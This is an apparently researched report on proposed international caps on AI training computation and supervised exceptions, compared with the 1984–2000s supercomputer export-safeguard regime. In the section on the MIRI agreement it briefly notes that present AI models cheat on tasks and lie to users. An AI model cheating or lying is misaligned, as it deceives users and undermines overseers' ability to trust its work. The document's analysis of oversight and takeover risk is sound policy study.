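# Supervised supercomputing projects under multinational oversight as an alternative to a ban on large-scale computation

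## The proposed ban on large-scale computation and the supervised exception

The ban on large-scale computation is a proposed international rule that would forbid anyone, including governments, from running the very large computations that produce the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its supporters fear that these models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks, and believe that nobody yet knows how to control it. A supervised exception would keep the ban as the default but allow a few licensed computations, called supervised projects, at known sites watched by outside inspectors. The supervising body is the international organisation that licenses or inspects a project, and the host state is the country where the computer is located.

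As of December 2026, no treaty caps the size of an AI computation, and no international body licenses or inspects one. Such rules appear only in a handful of draft treaties, essays and scenarios, which differ on what should happen to the world's AI chips.

### How a large model comes about, and why the chips matter

A current AI model consists of hundreds of billions, sometimes trillions, of numbers called weights. Engineers start with arbitrary weights, feed in text or other data, and let a program adjust the weights a little at a time to reduce the model's errors. This computation is called a training run. It usually starts with pre-training on an enormous amount of data, followed by post-training, in which developers shape the model for particular uses. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Inference needs much less hardware than training,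 and anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model.

The size of a computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The speed of a machine is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common AI chips of 2025, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and the drafts use it as a yardstick. A machine of 16 H100-equivalents is as fast as 16 H100s, whatever chips it contains. Ten thousand H100s running for a hundred days at half their theoretical speed perform roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its own draft agreement. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for over twenty years.

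Software is hard to control by treaty because model weights can be sent over a network in hours and a better algorithm can be described in a short paper. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the standard reasons why chips are easier to control. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Owners can restrict access to physical chips far more easily than to data or code. Computing power is also easy to measure and report, and very few companies can make the chips.

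Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced ones. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce this supply chain, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Large data centres are also hard to hide. One Nvidia H100 chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them draws as much as a small city, and satellites can detect its buildings, transmission lines and heat. A site buried in a mountain would still need energy, and by the essay's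 rough calculation, 10,000 chips running on diesel generators would burn about one tank truck of fuel a day.

All this holds only while dangerous training needs a great many chips. The essay states this condition explicitly, gives a figure of more than 100,000 chips for a leading model, and predicts that the number will fall as algorithms improve.

### Yudkowsky's ceiling and the 2023 draft treaty

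The call for a ban reached a general audience on 29 March 2023, when Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, published an article in TIME. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky thought the letter was better than nothing but did not sign because he thought it asked for too little.

Yudkowsky argued that nobody can calculate in advance when a system will become smarter than people, so a laboratory might cross that threshold without noticing. He also argued that nobody knows how to make a system care about human beings, and that a sufficiently intelligent system that did not care would end up killing everyone. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but in his view the first serious failure here would leave no one alive to learn from it. He thought the safety problem could easily take thirty years to solve, so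 he considered a six-month pause far too short.

The policy he drew from this has no end date. States would shut down all large clusters of GPUs (the chips that most AI runs on), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The cap would fall over the years, because better algorithms can reach the same ability with fewer operations. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a level of ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach would take about 4 × 10^22 five years later.

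The ban would not exempt governments or armies. Yudkowsky argues that the technology "can have no true owner", so it makes no difference whose laboratory builds it. He considered one exception, for models trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and not to the point where they start talking or planning, but he would drop it if it complicated the negotiations. The exception depends on what the model learns and does not involve inspectors, licences or trusted operators.

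Yudkowsky also wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, members should be willing to destroy the cluster from the air, even at some risk that the country would retaliate with nuclear weapons. Two days later, after readers had taken him to be proposing nuclear strikes, he added that he was not, and that he did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

Later that year Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, turned the idea into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which uses two thresholds where Yudkowsky had one. Above the Moratorium Threshold, states would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems, including military ones. Between that threshold and a lower Danger Threshold, developers could continue if they showed they followed safeguards such as outside audits, information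 security and estimates of the probability of harm. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which the draft describes as "imperfect proxies" for what a model can do.

The draft is least detailed on verification. States would report their own large stocks of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith over outside investigators and an international agency, so the prohibition would bind them before they had agreed on an inspectorate. Once established, the agency would adjust the thresholds and do its own research on very powerful systems. It could lift the moratorium on "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti had co-written a companion proposal for a single exempt facility, but the treaty does not mention it. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps* noted the omission with approval.

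### The MIRI agreement of 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed version of the proposed ban. Scher and colleagues argue that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that governments do not tolerate anything near that risk in nuclear power or other hazardous industries. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. These estimates are opinions, with no accident record behind them. They are a good argument for caution but a weaker one for any particular treaty. To justify a halt, Scher and colleagues also need the premise that developers will not learn to align a superintelligence (give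 it aims compatible with human ones) before somebody builds it. Their main reason is that developers cannot yet stop present models from cheating on tasks or lying to users, but they acknowledge that they do not defend the premise in full.

The agreement has fifteen articles and rests on the United States and China. These two form the Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, and each can veto the decisions of a technical body that does the daily work. In outline:

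- Members prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. (Miotti's moratorium starts at the same figure, though he counts 32-bit operations and MIRI 16-bit ones or their equivalent.) Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the spot.
- Any group of chips faster than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to stand in a declared and monitored facility. This backs up the limit on training, because sixteen H100s running flat out would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.
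- The technical body follows new chips from the factory onwards.
- Members restrict research into more efficient training and into anything that would defeat the monitoring, since a cap on FLOP alone would leak a little more every year.
- Against a state or group that tries to build superintelligence regardless, members may use sanctions and, as a last resort, narrowly targeted cyber or military attacks.

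Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, exposing secrets to inspectors, and giving governments tools that they could abuse.

The leading proposal for a ban already contains a supervised exception. The fourth paragraph of Article IV lets the technical body authorise activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, which may include training runs above the prohibited size, under its oversight. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council for this. In the November 2025 text, the head of the technical body decides, and either the United States or China can veto the decision. The paragraph's examples are mostly narrow applications, so it is hard to read it as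 allowing a large general-purpose model. But Scher and colleagues include a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the conditions that might one day justify lifting the restrictions. They place supervised development of advanced AI at the end of the halt, after years of successful alignment research, while advocates of supervised projects would start them much sooner.

### Banning the computation or banning the result

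A ban on large-scale computation would forbid one means of reaching superintelligence and everything else that computation could produce, whereas a ban on superintelligence would forbid only the outcome. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. A person could sign that statement without wanting to shut down any data centres.

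Leahy and Alfour take roughly this position in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI. They want a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, and treat computing power as a "precursor" that states should monitor and regulate but that armies, scientists and businesses have good reasons to keep. They oppose a ban on new data centres in the US alone, because companies would build abroad or get more out of the centres they already have. Training GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 originally, and training an equal model now costs about $73, so much progress can happen without new data centres.

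If a treaty prohibited only superintelligence itself, inspectors would have to recognise it. MIRI's legal definition of superintelligence is an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test for that. The FLOP a training run will use can at least be estimated before it begins. Both treaty drafts therefore prohibit superintelligence and also cap computation. Under MIRI's draft, anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorisation is legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

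A limit on training runs also differs from a limit on machines. Weather forecasting is not a training run, so the FLOP caps in these drafts would not apply to it. The MIRI rule on chips would apply, because it covers every supercomputer. Forecasters could continue their work, but only at a declared site.

Neither kind of limit deals well with models that already exist. Notes on the MIRI draft at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe verifying that nobody is training a new model as much easier than verifying that an old one is not doing dangerous research. The notes treat this as tolerable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. That reason is weaker now. Leahy and Alfour describe AI as in use for most software development, and writing software is a large part of AI research. A regime that began today would probably also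 have to monitor inference closely, which Scher and colleagues concede requires more invasive controls.

### Four ways to treat the machines

Getting rid of all AI chips is the simplest way to be sure that nobody misuses them. David Krueger's *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) proposes an international commitment to eliminate advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, with compensation for the companies and a buyback for stray chips. Krueger, an AI researcher, worries that if the hardware stays, governments will drift towards mass surveillance as dangerous AI gets cheaper to build.

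MIRI considered destroying the chips but chose monitoring instead. Destruction would lengthen the breakout time (the time between deciding to break the rules and reaching the forbidden result), perhaps to a decade or more, because a violator would first have to build a chip industry. But monitoring lets people keep existing AI services, and it gives countries a reason to join, since only members may keep using the chips. The notes on the draft compare this to the inspections under which states without nuclear weapons may hold nuclear material. MIRI's proposal is milder than the shutdown its founder demanded in 2023.

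Other proposals would let some developers go further. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one multinational facility a monopoly on advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, prefers several developers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the project's plan is a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries advance slowly and disclose everything except their model weights. In *AI 2040*, the project's scenario for this plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

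| Position | Who may train very large models | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy or switch off the chips | Nobody | Krueger; Yudkowsky in TIME, for large clusters |
| Cap training, allow monitored use of chips | Nobody, apart from narrow exceptions in MIRI's draft | Scher and colleagues at MIRI; Miotti, with weaker monitoring |
| Cap everyone except one multinational facility | The shared facility | Hausenloy and colleagues |
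| License several national facilities under international inspection | Licensed projects in several countries | AI Futures Project, the nearest match |

The last row needs a caveat because the AI Futures Project writes more about companies than national facilities, and *AI 2040* is a scenario with no treaty text. Many people would also reject the whole table. Scher and colleagues list several rival strategies that involve no cap. One is to race ahead while slowing one's opponents, for which they cite 2024 writings by Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

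Signs of international cooperation on AI have been mixed in 2026. In July, Brookings published *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). By September, catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting of the American and Chinese presidents, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The same month, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint, and Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed their call and asked for practical solutions. In November, Mahmood (2026) wrote in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that Washington wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. Scher and colleagues, in the July conference version of their paper, still say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. An AI treaty would also have to create its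 inspectorate from nothing, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency was already more than ten years old when the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it inspections to carry out.

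## How exported supercomputers were supervised from 1984 to the 2000s

Governments have supervised large computers in other countries before. From 1984 the United States and Japan, then the only makers of supercomputers, sold them to many foreign buyers on condition that someone monitored what the machines computed. The two governments were concerned about their use for nuclear weapons, missiles and code-breaking, not AI. But their officials had to settle questions that any supervised AI project would also face, such as which machines to cover, who may load a program and whether an inspector may visit at short notice.

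### The arrangement between Washington and Tokyo

Cray Research, an American company, released its first supercomputers in the mid-1970s. CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, kept the machines out of communist countries, but two gaps remained. By the early 1980s Japanese firms could also build supercomputers, so a customer who was refused an American machine could buy a Japanese one. Soviet-bloc scientists could also visit Western universities and run programs on the supercomputers there. According to *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of then-secret U.S. Department of State papers, such visitors had already used American supercomputers for hundreds of hours.

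In March 1984 the Reagan administration decided to approach Japan, and Japan agreed that both countries would attach a "no access" clause to their foreign supercomputer sales. The clause barred nationals of the communist countries on CoCom's list from using the machines, wherever the machines were located. There were few machines to watch, since outside the Defense Department the world had only 109 American-made supercomputers, 65 of them in the United States.

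The officials expected monitoring to work mainly as a deterrent. They agreed that a visiting scientist would be unlikely to try serious weapons work on a Western machine if he had reason to think somebody would look at the work. This was a working group's opinion, and the papers cite no test of it.

Japan enforced the international arrangement at home and had refused about three dozen visa applications by August 1985. The United States had no such rule for its own machines. William Schneider, the under secretary of state in charge, told other agencies they needed a domestic equivalent if the arrangement was to last. The National Science Foundation, which was paying for four new university centres, replied that there were too many remote terminals to secure. The working group also considered "indirect access", under which the managers of a computing centre would screen foreign scientists'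 programs and monitor the work. Indirect access would have preserved some scientific cooperation, but the group saw that Washington could not freely allow it at home while insisting on a complete bar in every country that bought a machine.

For seven years the United States and Japan did not publish their export terms. They coordinated exports of about ten machines, listed by name. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, reports that American manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary and suspected that Japan was more lenient with its own companies.

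In June 1991 the governments replaced the list of names with a speed threshold. They now defined a supercomputer as any computer above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a speed that officials calculated from the machine's design. Each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. The two would also consult before every export to a country that posed a security or proliferation risk, for instance because it had not signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991).

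Supervision of an exported supercomputer depended on its destination. Sales between the United States and Japan carried no controls, and sales to Britain or France carried very light ones. A buyer in Sweden or South Korea had to sign a security safeguard plan, and in riskier countries the buyer's government had to certify it as well. Buyers in countries such as Iran could expect a refusal. The two supplier states licensed their own companies and exchanged information, but there was no international inspectorate.

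### What the buyer signed

The 1991 safeguards included constant monitoring by security personnel, inspection of programs, and limits on who could use the computer and for what, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned*. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, gives a full standard plan on its page *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The plan was worded in 2006 or later and uses a newer unit for speed, but it contains everything on the 1991 list.

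The buyer first promised to use the computer only for activities that the bureau had approved. The plan also named forbidden uses: nuclear explosives, rockets and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, plants for chemical or biological weapons, nuclear fuel plants in countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and national security work that the exporting country's government had not authorised. The general promise was probably more useful to an inspector, because any unapproved program broke the plan and nobody had to prove that it was related to a weapon.

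Several clauses protected the machine itself. The buyer could not re-export it, or pass it to anyone else in the same country, without written permission. The buyer also could not add processors or connect it to other equipment to make it faster, and had to keep it in a secure building, guarded against theft and intruders at all times.

The computer had to run software that let in only authorised people, detected attempts to break in, limited usage and logged who did what. Security staff watched it round the clock. They supervised every new account, changed passwords often and at unpredictable intervals, and had to refuse a password to anyone whose work did not fit the licence. They inspected programs "as necessary" and removed any that broke the conditions. They read the usage logs and kept them for at least two years, and they looked after the backup tapes to stop users hiding or altering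 files on them.

The plan defined "computational access" as the ability to create, load or execute a program. Retrieving stored results or entering data into an approved program, as a bank clerk does with a transaction, did not count. The bureau could therefore let many people benefit from a machine while only a few could decide what it computed. Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could have no access without American authorisation, though a commercial buyer only had to keep them from programming the machine. Remote computational access required the bureau's agreement, and the buyer then had to keep an audit trail of every user.

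Finally, the buyer accepted inspection on short notice. American officials could analyse any program run on the machine, compare current and archived logs with the licence, and check each user. The buyer also had to report suspected security breaches immediately to the exporter's representatives, not to the American government.

Much of this depended on the buyer's honesty. The standard plan does not specify who employs the security staff, but the buyer signed it, so they were presumably his own. An inspector who came once a year would be reading logs that the buyer had kept. For most commercial buyers, the bureau required only the buyer's signature. For military buyers, universities and particularly fast machines, it usually also wanted a certificate from the buyer's government, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance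 Computer Licenses*. The exporter could help with the paperwork but could not handle the signed plan, which went from the buyer to his government and then to the American embassy. By 2004, about 90% of licences for the countries of concern carried the standard plan without additions.

Arquilla (1996), in *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive*, describes a stricter arrangement as typical. Technicians employed by the manufacturer ran the supercomputer in a separate, secured building. The buyer could not enter the building or control the machine, and received only the results. This is the closest recorded arrangement to a supervised project as this report uses the term, because outsiders controlled what the machine did from day to day. The 1995 export rules did not require it, even for the fastest machines. Buyers disliked it, and India refused it.

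### India's weather computer

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. A fast machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while slower ones took more than 150 hours, over half the period being forecast. The talks stalled for a year because the United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, which India said would infringe its sovereignty. By December 1986, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, most observers believed Washington had dropped both demands.

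The governments signed in October 1987, after India had accepted a single-processor Cray XMP-14 instead of the two-processor XMP-24 it had asked for. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that the price was $20 million and that Cray had until then sold the model only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company. The machine went to a weather centre in New Delhi, where it was under direct American security until 1994, according to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray*. They do not describe the security, but American guards and Indian operators would fit both accounts.

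In 1992 the Indian press complained of American high-handedness because aeronautical engineers had asked to use the weather computer for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and the safeguards had kept them out. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) attributes the story to Cray officials, who cited it to show that a second sale would be safe. It is good evidence that supervision can hold against an open request from the host country's own defence programme, but it doesn't show whether the guards would have noticed a missile calculation disguised as meteorology.

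For the second sale, Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the Bush administration argued for two years about the safeguards, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then India had spent the same sum on its own computer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, commercially available processors. The Param sold for $350,000, and its 14 buyers included two research institutes in Russia. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a Washington group, thought the outcome vindicated the policy because India had to do the work itself. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) recounts that other supporters of the policy argued that the delay had held back Indian nuclear weapons. But the outcome was poor for a system of supervision, because India now had fast computers that no American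 could inspect.

The home-made machines were not full substitutes. An engineer who had moved from the Param's developer to Cray's new owner told Martin and Raghuram that the weather program gave inexact results on the Param. The developer's director disputed this. But India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own supercomputer, was planning to buy a Cray. Buyers had a reason to accept supervision as long as the supervised machine was clearly better than any they could build themselves.

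### Two kinds of sale to Israel

In November 1994 the United States approved the export of a 5,225-MTOPS Cray to a computing centre that served Israel's leading universities, several of which did work related to nuclear weapons or missiles. Under the security plan, Cray's staff would have access to the machine at all times, but they would not watch it constantly and could not disable it if someone misused it. The company expected Washington to learn of a large, suspicious calculation, and Washington could then ask the Israeli government for a copy.

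In the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, an American official who opposed the sale called the conditions "just a fig leaf." Israel was allowed to design aircraft on the machine, and he argued that even an expert could hardly tell the air-flow calculations for an aircraft from those for a missile, at least not well enough to support a diplomatic protest. This objection is more fundamental than the complaints about passwords because better logs would not resolve it. If a permitted program and a forbidden one perform almost the same arithmetic, an inspector can read every line and still be unable to tell which one was run.

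The Department of Energy eventually accepted the export of the large Cray but opposed several smaller computers in the same batch that were meant for individual universities. It reasoned that a scientist who wanted to work on a bomb would be less likely to be caught using a small machine in his own building. This is an argument for concentrating computation on a few shared machines, but it weakens as small machines become fast enough for the forbidden work.

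The other sale was to Israel's Ministry of Defense, which wanted a 2,625-MTOPS Cray for a secret site. In October 1995 experts from five federal agencies voted against it because no American would be able to enter the site and check what the machine was doing. A Cray official said the computer "was going into a black hole". Soon afterwards the administration changed its export policy, so that a computer below 7,000 MTOPS no longer counted as a supercomputer or needed a security plan. The Risk Report's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* found that officials then approved the sale, although Americans still could not enter the site to check how the computer was used.

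### China and the right to visit

For years the United States sold fast computers to China with no way to find out where they ended up. In April 1997 a Commerce Department official told Congress that 47 American-made supercomputers were in use there. That year Sun Microsystems had to bring one machine back to the United States after investigators found it at a Chinese army weapons research institute in Changsha. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), states that one of Sun's Hong Kong distributors had sold it without a licence.

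According to their report, China did not allow American officials to visit exported computers until 1998. But William Schneider, who had chaired the 1985 supercomputer meeting and was now out of office, told the Senate that such checks had been routine in the 1980s and that the government had since abandoned them. Either way, there were no checks in the mid-1990s, when the exports grew.

Congress reacted in late 1997 with a law that required a visit to every exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS in China, Russia, India and other countries of concern. China agreed to terms for visits in 1998. A House committee wanted more, but the Clinton administration replied that it could not get any country to accept visits without notice, and that inspecting every site regardless of risk would be wasteful. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were outstanding. The official responsible explained that many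 of the uninspected machines were by then too slow to need controls. He also testified that the Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

### The threshold and the desktop computer

The limit of 195 MTOPS lasted less than three years. The figures below give the speed above which an export to a country of concern needed strict safeguards or an individual licence. They come from Goodman and colleagues, Johnston, Arquilla, and McLoughlin and Fergusson.

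| Date | Threshold in MTOPS | What other machines could do |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Engineering workstations passed this level by 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Russia's and China's best home-built machines reached about the same |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Widely sold systems reached 4,000 to 5,000 in mid-1995 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones | A mass-produced Pentium multiprocessor managed about 4,000 |
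| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | One Itanium processor managed 6,500, and a popular 32-processor server 190,000 |

In 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1991. That threshold rose almost a thousandfold in eleven years, doubling about every thirteen months. After 2005 governments replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops.

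Goodman and colleagues had explained in 1995 why this was likely to happen. Their method compares two speeds. The first is the speed below which control is hopeless, because factories make so many machines of that class, so small and sold through so many dealers, that a determined buyer will get one. The second is the speed at which the least demanding application worth denying to an adversary begins. A threshold makes sense only if it lies between them. In mid-1995 they put the first speed at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found one cluster of important military research applications that began at about 7,000, and another, of military operations such as battlefield surveillance, at about 10,000. This left room for a threshold at the time, but they expected the lower speed to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

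The administration drew on this study when it revised its rules in 1996, and set the threshold for civilian buyers at 7,000 MTOPS, the top of the available range. Goodman and colleagues had advised the government to repeat the study every year and to keep a list of the applications that needed a controlled machine. Congress's auditors later found that officials had raised the threshold based on what was on the market and had never determined which military uses they were trying to prevent.

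Johnston considers the supervision system effective until the mid- to late 1980s, while supercomputers were still large, scarce and dependent on long-term support from the manufacturer. These traits made supervision workable. For example, a thief would have needed Cray's engineers to keep a stolen machine running. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a joint American and Russian paper, reports that even in the early 1990s Cray had only a little over 300 of its main machines installed worldwide, while manufacturers were selling about 500,000 workstations a year. It also describes how engineers had begun to link workstations into clusters that could replace a Cray.

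The regime's effectiveness in its best years is harder to judge than these accounts suggest. Goodman and colleagues call the controls effective beyond reasonable expectations, since few cases are known in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War. But CoCom's policy was to sell the Soviet bloc no supercomputers at all, so this record is mainly a result of refusing sales. The evidence on supervised machines is limited to a handful of cases like India's, and it would not include disguised misuse that nobody detected.

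Commercial pressure weakened the controls as much as technology did. American companies argued that they were losing sales to Japanese, European and Taiwanese competitors, and one industry-minded council put the losses from the remaining controls at $640 million and 12,240 jobs. Governments that were also promoting exports found these arguments hard to resist. The partnership with Japan also suffered. In 1993 the United States wanted to raise the joint threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would go no further than 1,500. When the United States sought a much larger rise in 1995, American industry accused Japan of stalling to protect its own manufacturers, as Odessey (1995) reported in *Relaxation of Export Controls on Computers Will Go Ahead*. The State Department considered ending the accord if Japan would not accept a suitable figure, according to a memo cited in the Wisconsin Project's *Japan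 Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*.

Under the rules that followed, exporters could decide whether a buyer in Russia or China was civilian, and civilian buyers needed no licence for computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS. In February 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy announced that his ministry had bought several computers from Silicon Graphics of California. They ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for a military buyer, and were going to Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Silicon Graphics said the Russians had told it the machines were for environmental science. The laboratory's website mentioned nuclear explosives, and a Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed it as a weapons design facility. Milhollin told Congress that the United States would probably never have known about the sale if the minister had not boasted of it.

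### What carries over to AI data centres

The largest AI data centres resemble the supercomputers of 1985 more than the desktops of 2004, because they are few, expensive and conspicuous. Many clauses of the safeguard plan would suit them with little change, such as those that restrict machines to approved uses, require logs to be kept for two years and forbid upgrades without permission. The definition of computational access also fits well. Someone who types a question into a chatbot enters data into an approved program, whereas someone who starts a training run loads and executes a new one. A supervising body could leave chatbot users alone and license those who train models, at least until AI agents that write and run their own programs make the distinction unclear.

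The hardware is less alike. A Cray was a single machine that its maker installed and maintained. An AI cluster consists of thousands of identical chips, like the Param and the workstation clusters that defeated the old rules. Its owner can split it up, move part of it or add to it, and can keep it running without the manufacturer's technicians. The old regime never tracked ordinary processors, and in 2003 the United States stopped controlling most exports of them. MIRI's plan to track AI chips from the factory onwards is meant to close this gap, but it would require far more record-keeping than a list of 109 machines.

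In one respect, supervising computation suits AI better than it suited nuclear weapons, because nobody can make a large AI model without large-scale computation. Computers helped weapon designers but were not essential. The first atomic bombs were designed with slide rules, and a useful simulation of a nuclear explosion needs secret data from real tests. Denying someone a supercomputer therefore slowed a weapons programme at most.

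The two levels that Goodman and colleagues compared would behave differently for AI, though. The computing power needed to design a given missile stayed roughly constant while cheap machines caught up with it. With AI, the computing power needed for a given capability also falls, so the range of workable thresholds narrows from both sides. Exporters pressed for a higher limit every year or two, and they usually got it. A limit on training runs would have to come down instead, against the same kind of commercial pressure. The history of MTOPS gives little reason to expect governments to lower the limit without a rule that does so automatically.

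The old regime also gave the sellers more power than the buyers. The United States and Japan could refuse to sell India and Israel the supercomputers they wanted, and did not open their own weapons laboratories to outside inspectors. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be both host and inspector, and neither would be asking the other for a supercomputer. The United States still licenses exports of advanced AI chips, which gives it some of a seller's leverage, but that leverage shrinks as China learns to make its own chips, just as it shrank when India learned to build supercomputers.

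In the early 1990s, Goodman, Levin and colleagues had already proposed a less one-sided arrangement, in which governments or the United Nations would run international computing centres. Researchers would submit detailed proposals, and the staff would supervise the projects they accepted, under continuous surveillance by the international community. The group warned that in earlier schemes it had been hard to tell applications apart while they were running. One of the five writers, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. A few years later, after the United States had refused it export licences, Russia reportedly evaded the controls to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at the same laboratory. The United States demanded them back, but after two years of negotiation it settled for their removal to a commercial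 computing centre in the same town.

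## Which computations need permission

The drafts limit the total FLOP used to train a model, however long training takes. They also limit the number of chips in one place, whatever programs the chips run.

A regime needs to limit both training runs and the machines that can perform them. Inspectors need the limits on machines to know where to look for a forbidden training run. The limits on training runs are needed because the operators of licensed sites could otherwise compute whatever they liked. For example, a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s, working at half their theoretical speed, performs 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second and would pass 10^24 FLOP in under six hours.

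### The proposed values and the reasons for them

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose these values:

| | Free | With inspectors' approval | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training run | Up to 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Post-training, including any further training of a model older than the agreement | Up to 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^23 FLOP |
| Group of chips | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | Any larger group, at a declared and monitored site | Any larger group elsewhere |

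MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* treats a limit on computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a substitute for a limit on what a model can do. Limiting abilities directly would be preferable, but developers can measure them only after training, when it may be too late. An operator can estimate FLOP in advance, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips. The total also rises with the cost of the run and, roughly, with the ability of the model.

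Nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. Companies use small experiments and "scaling laws" to predict a large model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. But these laws hold only while algorithms and data stay the same, and someone would still have to work out what abilities a given loss implies. MIRI therefore calls its thresholds a gamble that 10^24 FLOP are too few to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 are too few even with methods developed illegally afterwards.

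Because of this uncertainty, MIRI set the ban's threshold below the computation used to train models that people were already using without disaster. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs only about a million dollars, so the ban would affect many developers beyond the few richest companies. MIRI also expected methods to improve during the one or two years before an agreement took effect. The lower threshold, 10^22, is high enough that hobbyists would not reach it by accident, and models trained with that much computation have so far looked harmless.

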